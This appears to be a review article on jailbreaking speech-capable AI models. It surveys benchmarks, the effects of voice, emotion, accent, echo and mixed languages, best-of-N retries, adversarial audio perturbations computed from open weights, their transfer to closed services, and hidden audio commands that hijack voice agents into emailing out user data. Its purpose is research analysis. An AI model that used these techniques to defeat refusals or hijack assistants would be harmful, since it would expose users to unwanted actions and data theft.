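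The two studies also made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues gave the same speech model typed and spoken requests, so only the form of the request changed. Song and colleagues compared a speech model with a separate text model, so their figures combine the effect of speech with the effect of everything the developers did to turn one model into the other, including any additional safety training.

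Converting a jailbreak from text to speech can also make it less effective. Some of the automatically generated prompts contain jumbled strings that resemble typos, which the synthesiser spells out letter by letter. A jailbreak that depends on an exact sequence of characters may then fail. This could be one reason why three of the four models did better with speech, but it would not be evidence of how well their safety training works on audio.

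In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues found that safety training on text partly transfers to audio. This is more plausible than full transfer or none, and it fits the mixed results on plain spoken requests. VocalNet and Freeze-Omni refuse most of these requests, but LLaMA-Omni doesn't.

Peng and colleagues also found that safety generalises better from text to audio in models trained on interleaved data, where a single sequence might start in text, continue in speech and return to text. To predict what comes next, the model has to treat the spoken words as a continuation of the written ones. This should make its internal vectors for speech and text more similar, so a refusal learned in one would be more likely to work in the other.

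If that explanation is right, developers could improve the safety of a speech model without collecting spoken refusals. It would also support the idea that mismatched vectors cause LLaMA-Omni's problem. But the finding comes from comparing finished models, which also differ in their backbones, data and size. A better test would be to train the same backbone twice on the same material, once with text and audio interleaved and once with them separate, then run the same jailbreaks on both models.

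GPT-4o Audio seems to refuse requests at almost the same rate as cascades built on the text version of GPT-4o. In *AHELM*, three such cascades refused between 97.8% and 98.9% of the 180 recordings, and the two full-size versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4%. These differences amount to at most three requests.

### Closed models can do badly too

The safety results in *AHELM* are a useful corrective to the idea that closed models are safe and open ones aren't. The researchers ran their tests between February and June 2025. A selection of the 17 results follows:

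| System | Version | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | December 2024 | 99.4 |
| Cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o | November 2024 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | December 2024 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | May 2025 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (open) | March 2025 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio (open) | 2024 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 30.6 |
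| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | March 2025 | 25.0 |

Refusal rates differed mainly between OpenAI's models and all the others. Both open models refused more often than seven of the nine Gemini models. Newer versions weren't always safer, as the refusal rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by about half between May and September 2024.

Capability doesn't explain the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall in *AHELM* and transcribed noisy speech most accurately, with a word error rate of 3.9%. The October 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio transcribed it least accurately, with a word error rate of 82%, but refused 97.8% of the jailbreak recordings.

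OpenAI's models may have had an unfair advantage. The recordings come from published attacks on GPT-4o, and *AHELM* notes that OpenAI may have specifically patched that weakness before the tests. A model that has learned to resist a few known attacks could still be vulnerable to new ones.

A patch probably explains part of GPT-4o Audio's near-perfect score in *AHELM*, but not all of it. The model also did much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on AJailBench, which uses different prompts, with an attack success rate of 19.0% compared with 54.8%. The cascades' good results also suggest that any patch wasn't specific to the audio model. Still, 19.0% is far above the 0.6% of recordings that GPT-4o Audio failed to refuse in *AHELM*, so the near-perfect score is better evidence of resistance to that set of attacks than to jailbreaks in general.

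The low Gemini scores are also hard to interpret. The example that *AHELM* prints from this test is a question about how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images, a fairly mild request with no obvious disguise. Some of the recordings may therefore be closer to plain questions than to jailbreaks. If so, part of the difference between companies may come from which requests they want their models to refuse. The benchmark also reports only refusals, not how many of the other answers were harmful.

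Models that refuse many harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, but the safety test in *AHELM* includes no harmless requests. Another of its tests gives some indirect evidence. Models listened to long conversations and answered harmless questions about them, such as which kind of music the first speaker liked best, and could say that a question was unanswerable. When the December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio called a question unanswerable, it was wrong about 88% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models may have been more reluctant to answer in general. But Qwen2.5-Omni was wrong 79% of the time and still refused only half of the jailbreak recordings, so general reluctance can't fully explain the refusal rates.

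All of these versions are at least 18 months old, and none of the three benchmarks gives a current ranking of the companies. More recent results for closed models are mixed and mostly don't involve jailbreaks. The closed models did well on RedVox, but a preview of Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than half of the harmful requests in Han and colleagues' tests. To find out how well a current model resists spoken jailbreaks, a developer would have to test that version, preferably with attacks its maker hasn't seen.

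## What do voice, accent, language and background sound add to a jailbreak?

Unlike a typed request, a spoken one varies with the speaker's age, accent and mood, and with the room and its background noise. An end-to-end model takes in all of this along with the words. None of it should affect whether the model helps with a crime, but it does, though usually by less than the papers' abstracts suggest. When researchers keep the words fixed and change one feature of the sound, the share of harmful answers typically changes by a few percentage points, and it often falls. Larger effects come from a few fragile models, heavy echo, changing the language, and trying many versions of a request until one works.

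### Four points of attack

In their 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues sort attacks by where they act on the path from sound to answer:

- Semantic attacks change what the speaker says, for example by turning the request into role-play.
- Acoustic attacks change how the speaker sounds, such as the accent, emotion, age or pace.
- Signal attacks alter the recording itself, for example with noise or echo. Some attackers compute the alteration from the model's weights.
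- Embedding attacks interfere with the vectors or audio tokens that the model derives from the recording.

Semantic attacks work much the same way in text, so the other three types show what sound adds. The boundaries between the types are slightly unclear, because Feng and colleagues count a change of language as acoustic even though translation replaces every word.

This matters for their most effective attack, which raised the share of harmful answers from 7.1% to 45.8%. It allowed twenty combinations of voice and language per request, and only about one in seven recordings was in English, so most changed the words as well as the voice. When the attacker instead had twenty differently edited copies of one English recording, the share was 22.3%. Role-play reached 37.6% in a single try and took about 12 seconds per request, compared with 75 seconds for the twenty voice and language combinations.

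The models behind these averages differed widely. Editing the recording barely affected Qwen3-Omni, Fun-Audio-Chat and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which gave harmful answers to 1–3% of requests even after twenty tries. Changing the voice and language raised their rates to 24–44%. Language seems the likelier cause, but the study varied language, accent, emotion, age, gender and pace together, so their effects can't be separated. Audio Flamingo 3 was more vulnerable to edited recordings (62%) than to new voices and languages (55%).

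### The same words with a different sound

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, turned 4,700 harmful questions into speech and made 20 edited versions of each. Each version kept the same words and changed only one of speed, pitch, intonation, emphasis, accent, emotion or background noise. An answer counted as harmful if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe and it was more than 50 words long, which excluded brief acknowledgements.

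The table shows the results for the more explicit questions. The last two columns give the largest fall and the largest rise that any single edit caused, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful answers, unedited (%) | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | −13.6 | +4.0 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | −27.6 | +21.4 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | −22.9 | +28.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18.2 | −8.1 | +7.9 |
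| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −7.7 | +1.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | −2.2 | +5.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | −0.5 | +5.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.7 | −0.4 | +1.5 |

Across 180 comparisons (nine models with 20 edits each), the rate of harmful answers rose in 100 and fell in 75. Outside the two SALMONN models, only 6 of 140 comparisons showed a rise of more than five points. For Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, 19 of the 20 edits made harmful answers less common, perhaps because the edits made the speech harder for the models to understand. The effects on less explicit questions were mostly smaller.

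No audio edit consistently made jailbreaks succeed more often. Speeding up the speech raised the success rate by 14 points on SALMONN-7B but lowered it by 23 points on SALMONN-13B. The SALMONN models are also a poor guide to how other models behave, since in a later study SALMONN-13B refused 62% of harmless requests and could hardly transcribe speech.

To find out why models differ, Cheng and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of three models in two dimensions. In all three, the audio encoder grouped recordings mainly by the type of edit rather than by what the speaker said. By the final layers, these groups had largely merged in Qwen2-Audio but stayed apart in SALMONN-7B, with MiniCPM-o in between. A model may therefore resist these edits if its backbone discards irrelevant differences in sound. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models and a type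 of plot that can distort distances.

#### Emotion

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of emotion in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They synthesised AdvBench's 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three strengths each, for a total of 8,320 clips, keeping the words and the speaker's characteristics constant. Each recording was included only if at least three trained annotators agreed on its emotion and strength. GPT-4o then judged the answers of ten models.

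The paper emphasises how much the rate of harmful answers varied with the emotion in the voice. MiniCPM-o's rate was 3.3% for a neutral voice and 8.0% for an angry one, and SALMONN-13B's was 72.9% for a neutral voice and 81.0% for a disgusted one. But SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT had their highest rates when the voice was neutral, and Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 0.4% for every emotion.

Emotion makes some models less safe and others safer, and these effects almost exactly cancel out. The published figures average 19.9% across the ten models for both neutral and emotional speech, so an attacker who doesn't know a model's particular weakness gains nothing on average by sounding upset.

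Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium-strength emotion is often the most dangerous. They tested each model with the emotion that had produced the most harmful answers from it. Medium strength had the highest rate of harmful answers in five of the ten models, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The larger differences don't fit this pattern. SALMONN-13B was least harmful at medium strength, and MiniCPM-o's rate rose from 3.7% for medium anger to 16.9% for strong anger, which is the clearest sign in this study that tone alone can weaken refusals.

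#### Wording, voice and age

People who are upset choose different words as well as sounding different. In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of wording and voice. They had GPT-4 rewrite harmful requests in emotional language, then synthesised the new text in voices of different emotions, ages and genders. They then trained a small network to choose the best style for each request. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage, with three tries per request.

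| | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) | MERaLiON (%) | Ultravox (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| With emotional wording | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| With a varied voice too | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| With the style chosen by the network | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 | 26.9 |

On average, the new wording added about eight points and the voice another seven. Having the network choose the wording and voice together added a further eight, which can't be divided between the two. The voice mattered mainly for MERaLiON and Ultravox. For the two Qwen models it added two or three points, which is about one request if this test used the same 50 requests as the main one.

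In *StyleBreak*, Li and colleagues also varied the voice while keeping the original words. An emotional voice raised the attack success rate by about nine points on average. This is hard to reconcile with the emotion study, where the rates for Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni changed by less than two points. The *StyleBreak* voices imitate clips from a varied speech collection, so the speaker probably changed along with the emotion. The two studies also used different judges, and the one in *StyleBreak* may overcount successes. It marked 22.2% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to the full attack as successes, but a second judge found policy violations in only 7.6%. Ultravox often agreed to help without giving any harmful details.

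Attacks succeeded 13.3 points more often on average in elderly voices than in children's voices, and 8.3 points more often in male voices than in female ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models are safer with high-pitched voices. Pitch alone probably isn't the reason, because raising it in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* made MiniCPM-o and both SALMONN models give more harmful answers. Models might instead be more careful when the speaker sounds like a child, which would be desirable, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

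### Accents and echoes

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) picked five open models that had refused at least 94% of harmful requests on VoiceBench. They compared two kinds of computer-generated accented English. The "natural" accents came from voices trained on English as people speak it in places such as Kenya, Singapore and Australia. The "synthetic" accents came from voices made for another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, reading English text.

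The words were English with both kinds of accent. The attack success rate averaged 2.0% for American English, 2.5% for the natural accents and 11.4% for the synthetic ones. Natural accents, which the voice had learned properly, therefore made almost no difference, but refusals weakened with synthetic accents, where a voice pronounced English by the rules of another language. Some learners of English speak a little like that, but the study did not test real speakers, so it is too early to conclude that models are less safe with foreign users.

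Echo had a much bigger effect. One type of reverberation raised the average rate from 2.0% to 17.6% for American English and from 2.5% to 35.4% for the natural accents. The accents therefore doubled the rate when this echo was added, though they had hardly changed it in clean recordings. In the worst combination of model, accent and echo, the rate rose from 4% to 61%.

These are by far the largest effects of a single change to the sound in any of the studies, and they may not be typical. The 2026 comparison included echo and reverberation among its edits, but twenty tries per request raised the average rate by just 15 points, about as much as Roh and colleagues achieved with one try in American English. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, judges and audio effects all differ. But it would be sensible to repeat the test on the model of interest before relying on the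 larger figures.

### Other languages, and two at once

Translating a request changes its words, so the fairest control for a spoken translation is the same translation in writing. Roh and colleagues tested six languages both ways. The average attack success rate was 3.9% for typed requests and 6.2% for spoken ones, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio of 3.1 highlighted in their abstract is for German alone, where the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.3%. In English, spoken requests succeeded slightly less often than typed ones.

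Bilingual people often switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, tested whether this weakens refusals. They translated 100 harmful requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and mixed the languages in all ten possible pairs. A native speaker checked the results, and a synthesiser read them in a single voice. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers from nine models into refusals, irrelevant answers ("deflections") and harmful answers. The averages were:

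| Request | Refused (%) | Irrelevant answer (%) | Harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Two languages, neither of them English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

Mixing English with another language made no clear difference to harmful answers. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows, 15.3 to 17.5 and 15.8 to 18.3, largely overlap.

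Mixing two languages other than English raised the rate by 4.5 points, but part of that increase may come from leaving out English, which was usually the safest language and is included in the single-language average. If the models had never given a harmful answer in English, the average for the other four languages would have been 20.5%, close to the 20.9% for the mixed requests. They did give some, so the true average is lower, and mixing probably has an effect of its own, though smaller than 4.5 points.

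Adding meaningless invented words to the requests had a larger effect. At the highest density, the average rate for single-language requests rose from 16.4% to 23.6%, even though the requests kept every original word. When Ceccatelli and colleagues asked the models what the invented words meant, the models mostly called them noise or gave them a harmless meaning. SALMONN was again an exception, giving fewer harmful answers as the number of invented words grew.

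None of this shows how much the sound itself contributes, because the study has no typed version of the mixed requests.

#### Do the models misunderstand, or fail to refuse?

Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that when a model answers a harmful request in mixed languages, the fault lies in its safety training rather than in a failure to understand the request. They point out that an answer counts as harmful only if it is on topic, which requires understanding the request. Poor understanding should therefore lead to more irrelevant answers and fewer harmful ones.

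In a test of 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, the share that the models carried out fell from 70.9% to 55.7% when the requests went from one language to a mixture without English. Irrelevant answers rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models understood less, yet harmful answers became more common.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the best support for the argument. It carried out 76.6% of the harmless requests in a single language and 74.4% of those in language mixtures without English, so it understood the mixtures almost as well. Its rate of harmful answers, however, rose from 2.7% for a single language to 7.9% for the mixtures.

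Ceccatelli and colleagues give more weight to Voxtral, which did well on spoken mathematics and topic recognition but gave harmful answers to 48% of requests overall. This shows that a capable model can be unsafe, but it is weak evidence about the effect of mixing languages, because Voxtral's rate was already 46.8% for single-language requests and rose by only three points for mixed-language ones.

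The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model either understands a request or doesn't. A model could recognise that a request is about charities and business models, and answer on topic, but miss the word that makes the plan a fraud. Such an answer would probably qualify, because the judge is instructed to count any on-topic response that helps towards the harmful goal. Han and colleagues found this kind of partial understanding when they tested multimodal assistants, where open models most often helped without recognising the harm.

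The refusal rate was 11.8 points lower for requests that mixed languages other than English than for single-language requests. Irrelevant answers replaced most of the lost refusals, rising by 7.3 points, while harmful answers rose by 4.5 points.

The judge was least reliable at telling irrelevant answers from harmful ones. Two people checked a sample of its labels and almost never disagreed with it about whether an answer was a refusal or harmful, but they considered 19% of the answers it had marked as harmful to be irrelevant. Agreement was lowest for mixtures without English. Ceccatelli and colleagues correctly say that this doesn't affect their main findings about refusals, but their argument about understanding depends on the distinction between irrelevant and harmful answers.

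Misunderstanding probably can't explain the whole rise in harmful answers, and for Gemini it explains very little. It is still quite possible that the weaker models understand the topic of a request without recognising that it is harmful. The remedy might be similar in either case, since training a model to refuse harmful requests in mixed speech would also give it practice at recognising them.

### Why many small variations add up

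A change that rarely works can still help an attacker who has many variations to try. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per try, this is 33% after twenty tries.

The real figure is lower when some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. If ten of 100 requests have a 19.1% chance of success per try and the other ninety have a 0.1% chance, the average is still 2%, but the expected success rate after twenty tries is only about 12%. By then, nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded and hardly any of the others have. After 200 tries the rate is about 26%, whereas it would be 98% if every request had a 2% chance.

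In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng and colleagues took 262 of their questions and made 32 versions of each by combining edits. They counted an attack as successful if any version succeeded.

| Model | Unedited recording (%) | Predicted by the formula for 32 tries (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 31.6 | over 99.9 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3 | 99 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.7 | 20 | 8.4 |

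The prediction is based on two false assumptions, that every question is equally easy and that every version is as effective as the original. The 32 versions also share words and edits, so when one fails, similar ones are more likely to fail. Even so, the attack works far better than any single edit. Nearly every individual edit made Qwen2-Audio slightly safer, but for almost half of the questions, at least one combination of edits got past it.

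Researchers call this method best-of-N, after *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which applied it to text and images as well as sound. That paper reported that success grows with the number of tries along a power law, a steady curve that would let developers test a model a few hundred times and estimate what thousands of tries would achieve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such a curve can arise. Each request follows the simple formula, but a long tail of very difficult requests makes the average improve more and more slowly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. If it is right, a forecast from a small test could be badly wrong, and developers would need to test with closer to the number of tries they are worried about.

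Li and colleagues found that changing the style of a spoken request on each try raised the success rate, while repeating it unchanged up to ten times did not. Repetition is worth testing because many models choose their words partly at random, so a second try can produce a different answer even when the recording is identical. In the 2026 comparison, the models always chose their most likely next word, so a repeated recording would have produced essentially the same answer and the gains must have come from the changes.

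Successful variations rarely work on other requests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* looked for combinations of edits that would work across a set of requests, and the best it found succeeded on 5% of them for one Gemini model and 8% for another. An attacker therefore has to start the search again for each request. This takes time and money, and a company that runs its own model could notice a user sending dozens of near-identical recordings, though nobody can notice this when the attacker is running a downloaded model.

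Judging errors also add up over many tries. GPT-4o Audio's increase from 0.7% to 8.4% means about 20 more questions succeeded across more than 8,000 recordings. A judge that wrongly marked one refusal in 400 as harmful would produce an increase of that size by itself. The 50-word minimum makes this less likely, because most refusals are short, but someone should check those 20 or so answers by hand before treating the increase as real. This is less of a concern in the 2026 comparison, where the judge marked only one success for Qwen3-Omni among 2,000 edited recordings, so it can't often have mistaken that model's refusals for harmful answers.

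## What can computed changes to the audio do, and why do open weights matter?

An attacker with a model's weights can calculate which change to a recording will make a harmful answer more likely, rather than trying different voices or background noises to see what works. Calculated changes can defeat most of a model's refusals while being almost too quiet to hear, but they usually fail on a different model. Open weights matter mainly because they make this calculation possible and because anyone who has them can also retrain the model.

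### Why sound gives an attacker more freedom than text

An attacker can also compute changes to a written request, but can only replace one word with another, even when the calculation shows that a slight shift away from a word would help. The attacker therefore has to try many replacements, and the result often looks like gibberish. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) gives these as reasons why attacks on text take a lot of computation and are hard to hide.

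A recording has no such gaps. The four-second question about the neighbour's flat is a string of 96,000 numbers, and an attacker can raise or lower each of them by any small amount. If every change makes the harmful answer slightly more likely, the effects add up, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the numbers mattered equally and the model responded in proportion, 96,000 coordinated changes would have about 310 times the typical effect of random ones (the square root of 96,000). Real models aren't that simple, but this adding up is why a computed change can work when much louder random noise doesn't.

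In textbook form, let x be the recording, δ the change and y the response the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that

- maximises p(y | x + δ), the probability that the model gives response y to the changed recording
- keeps every number in δ between −ε and ε, where ε is a small limit chosen to keep the change quiet.

Engineers describe how quiet a change is by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of whatever has been added to it:

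signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of speech ÷ power of change)

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the figure in decibels equals 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio of the speech's amplitude to the change's. A higher figure means a quieter change. At 60 decibels, the logarithm is 3, so the change has a thousandth of the speech's amplitude. At 10 decibels, it has about a third.

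Some models convert sound into audio tokens, which limits what an attacker can do. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed sounds that made 13 open models behave in ways their users hadn't asked for. The attacks succeeded 15% to 42% of the time on SpeechGPT and more than 90% of the time, on average, on the other models. The researchers attribute this difference to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens. GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,000 and was as easy to attack as models without audio tokens, so tokens alone offer little protection.

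### The first results on refusals

*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to test whether computed changes to the audio can overcome a speech model's refusals. The team, at Amazon, built its own audio-language models by joining a speech encoder to one of two open text models, Flan-T5-XL or Mistral-7B. Neither text model had explicit safety training, and they gave safe answers to only 2% and 4% of the harmful questions in the test. The team then deliberately trained its four speech models to refuse such questions, using data that included spoken safety examples, and they gave safe answers to between 81% and 98%.

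The test used 180 harmful questions that two leading text models had both declined to answer. Fifteen people read the questions aloud, which makes this one of the few safety tests with real voices. The team saved each reading at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant, so useless answers didn't inflate the results.

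With access to the weights, attacks succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally answered safely, though the abstract gives an average of 90%. The changes to the audio averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, less than a thousandth of its amplitude. Random noise succeeded on at most 7.3% of recordings, even with three tries per recording and some noise far louder than the computed changes.

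The attacks succeeded much less often when Peri and colleagues altered a recording to attack one model and then played it to another. Success ranged from 0% to 19.5% among their own models, averaging about 10% according to the abstract, even though those models had similar training, which should have helped the attacker. On SpeechGPT, built by another group, the computed changes succeeded on 6% and 10% of recordings, while random noise succeeded on more than 20%. The noise again had the advantage of three tries, but there is no sign that computing the changes helped.

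Adding random noise to every recording before it reached the model cut the attack success rate to 8.1% or less. An attacker who accounted for this defence raised the rate back to 68.2% on one model, but only with a change about 10 decibels quieter than the speech, which a listener could easily notice.

### One change for many requests

*SpeechGuard* tailored each change to a single recording. When it reused these changes on other questions, they succeeded on only 5% to 8% of the questions, even with ten changes tried on each. If that were true in general, an attacker would have to compute a new change for every request.

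Later work found that a change computed on several recordings at once can also work on new ones. Gupta and colleagues produced a one-second burst of noise for SALMONN-7B and played it before a clip they hadn't used in the calculation. They then typed in hateful or insulting prompts that SALMONN normally declined. The burst led to toxic answers 28% of the time on average, and 40% when they played it alone, compared with 8% for random noise. It also led to toxic answers to 14 of 24 harmless prompts. SALMONN is an unusually fragile model, and the test measured abusive answers rather than dangerous instructions.

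They also ran some of their sounds through Whisper, the speech recogniser whose encoder SALMONN uses. Whisper transcribed several of the louder ones, which are meaningless to a person, as first-person abuse, as if a hateful person were speaking. The quieter ones did not change the transcript, but the attack still worked up to 40% of the time, so a filter that checks the transcript would miss them.

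*AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 50 AdvBench requests. A separate change to the audio for each request produced harmful answers to at least 46% of the requests that each model had refused. A single change reused on new requests worked at least 73% of the time on Qwen-Audio.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes reusable changes that take effect only if the speaker is of a certain gender or uses a certain language. A safety test that uses one synthetic voice could easily miss them.

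### Carrying a change to another model

Only the developer has a closed model's weights, so an attacker has to compute the change on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. *AudioJailbreak* tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, and none of the changes computed on the eight open models got a harmful answer from it.

The abstract nevertheless says the attack "can jailbreak" GPT-4o Audio. This refers to a different test, in which a bystander plays a sound after the user's harmless question to make the model reply with a fixed, rude refusal. It worked for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the open model used. This is a nuisance rather than a jailbreak in the usual sense. The sound also seems to have included a spoken instruction to say the phrase, which may account for some of the success.

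The table compares these results with those from *SpeechGuard* and from the hijacking study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, who later attacked commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral.

| Change computed on | Played to | Attacker's goal | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's test models | Each other | Harmful answer | 0–19.5 |
| Amazon's test models | SpeechGPT | Harmful answer | 6–10 |
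| Seven open models | Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answer, ten tries | 0–4 |
| Seven open models | Mini-Omni | Harmful answer, ten tries | 35–58 |
| Eight open models | GPT-4o Audio | Harmful answer | 0 |
| Eight open models | GPT-4o Audio | Fixed phrase, ten tries | 13–34 |
| Voxtral Mini, downloaded | Voxtral Mini, Mistral's service | Hijacking | 52–97 |
| Voxtral Mini, downloaded | Voxtral Small, Mistral's service | Hijacking | 14–65 |

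Transfer between unrelated models is therefore very uneven. Some of the extreme results in *AudioJailbreak* also come from very small samples. One set of changes appears to transfer perfectly to SALMONN, but all of SALMONN's ten-try results are multiples of one third, which suggests that only three requests were left after the researchers excluded those it already answered without the changes.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying. Anyone can download the weights of the model that Mistral's service runs, or of a closely related one, so attackers can prepare the sound on their own computers. The attack still often worked on Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different and much larger backbone. Success rates on Microsoft's hosted version of Phi-4-Multimodal were 53% to 98%, similar to those for Voxtral Mini. All of these figures are for sounds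 that had already worked on the downloaded model, so an attacker's overall success rate would be somewhat lower.

Unlike jailbreaking, hijacking harms the user. The attacker hides a command in a meeting recording or a song, and the user unknowingly plays it to an assistant. The hijacked agents ran web searches, downloaded files and emailed out the user's information. Refusal rates are a poor measure of this danger, because a request to send an email isn't harmful in itself.

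Audio changes computed on a public model can still work on a privately fine-tuned version of it. *TransferBreaker* (2026) computed such changes on public speech recognisers, and they carried over strongly to fine-tuned versions. On an Arabic version of Whisper, the changes raised the word error rate from 24.7% to 110% (the rate can pass 100% because a recogniser can add words). These systems only transcribe speech, so the result concerns how well models understand speech, not whether they refuse requests.

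In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for transfer, also based on attacks that garble speech. They found that different speech encoders are sensitive to some of the same patterns of small changes to the audio. In a test on 30 recordings, one shared pattern alone raised the word error rate to 155% for HuBERT, a public encoder. The full attack raised it to 192%, and the part that wasn't shared raised it to only 26%. They had used HuBERT, among other encoders, to compute the attack, so the result is stronger evidence of a common weakness than of transfer to an unknown system.

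Garbling should also transfer more easily than jailbreaking, because almost any wrong transcript will do, whereas a harmful answer has to be both unsafe and on topic. Getting a model to produce a fixed phrase is somewhere in between. That would fit the results for GPT-4o Audio, though its safety training and filters probably also helped.

Attackers who want harmful answers from a closed model may do better with words than with computed changes to the audio. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested GPT-4o Realtime with AdvWave, an earlier optimisation-based attack, then added changes in wording and delivery. Success on one set of requests rose from 87% to 96%. The 87% is hard to reconcile with the 0% in *AudioJailbreak*. The most likely reason for the difference is that AdvWave kept adjusting to the target's responses, while *AudioJailbreak* transferred a finished recording, but the requests and judges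 also differed.

### Loudspeakers and compression

A change that works when the model receives the audio file directly may fail when played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort it. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played sounds from a laptop, recorded them on a phone and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio, trying to make it produce a fixed phrase such as "Hey Qwen". Sounds computed to tolerate distortion worked in all ten runs, while those computed without regard to playback never worked.

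*AudioJailbreak* did the same with harmful requests. When played from two metres away, the altered recordings got a harmful answer from Qwen-Audio within ten tries for 88% of the requests. The researchers measured the effect of distance only for the bystander attack, which succeeded 94% to 100% of the time at one metre and 30% to 70% at three. All the tests took place in one room, so results could be quite different in a noisy café or with a different microphone.

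In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues completely stopped their own recorded sounds from working by slightly changing the sampling rate or compressing the audio, but they warned that attackers could adapt to such simple processing. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) showed how in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*. Compression discards the parts of a sound that listeners hardly notice, which is where ordinary computed changes tend to lie, so the researchers put their change in the parts that compression keeps. Their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after moderate compression, while the success rate of an ordinary change prepared for the same compression never exceeded 26%.

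The attacks targeted a bank's voice agent, an interview-screening system and music classifiers, and succeeded if the model output a chosen text. They required the target model's weights, and the audio was sent digitally rather than through the air. The result means that compression is no longer a dependable defence for a service that runs an open model, but it doesn't show that anyone can attack a closed assistant this way over a loudspeaker.

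### What open weights change

Most published jailbreak scores for open models come from attacks that don't use computed changes to the audio. For example, Feng and colleagues attacked the ten open models they tested only in ways that don't require the weights. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user could do with these models, but not to what a capable attacker could do.

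Someone who wants harmful answers from a downloaded model can also retrain it instead of altering the audio. Tuning on selected harmless questions removed most of Kimi-Audio's refusals, and someone trying to remove them would presumably choose more effective data. A refusal rate measured on a released model therefore applies only to that version.

This holds for well-meaning developers too. Peri and colleagues trained one version of their Mistral model with and without ordinary, harmless instructions. Including them raised its helpfulness from 54% to 81% but lowered its safety score from 91.9% to 84.2%. The same addition raised the safety score from 72.5% to 81.4% for another version, whose backbone hadn't had the extra safety training in text. A company that adapts an open speech model can't assume that the original safety score still applies, or predict whether it has risen or fallen.

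Computed sounds are more dangerous to people who use someone else's system. An attacker can't retrain the model that Mistral or Microsoft hosts, but can test sounds on a copy of it. For this reason, Sadasivan and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, urge caution about releasing the weights of audio models.

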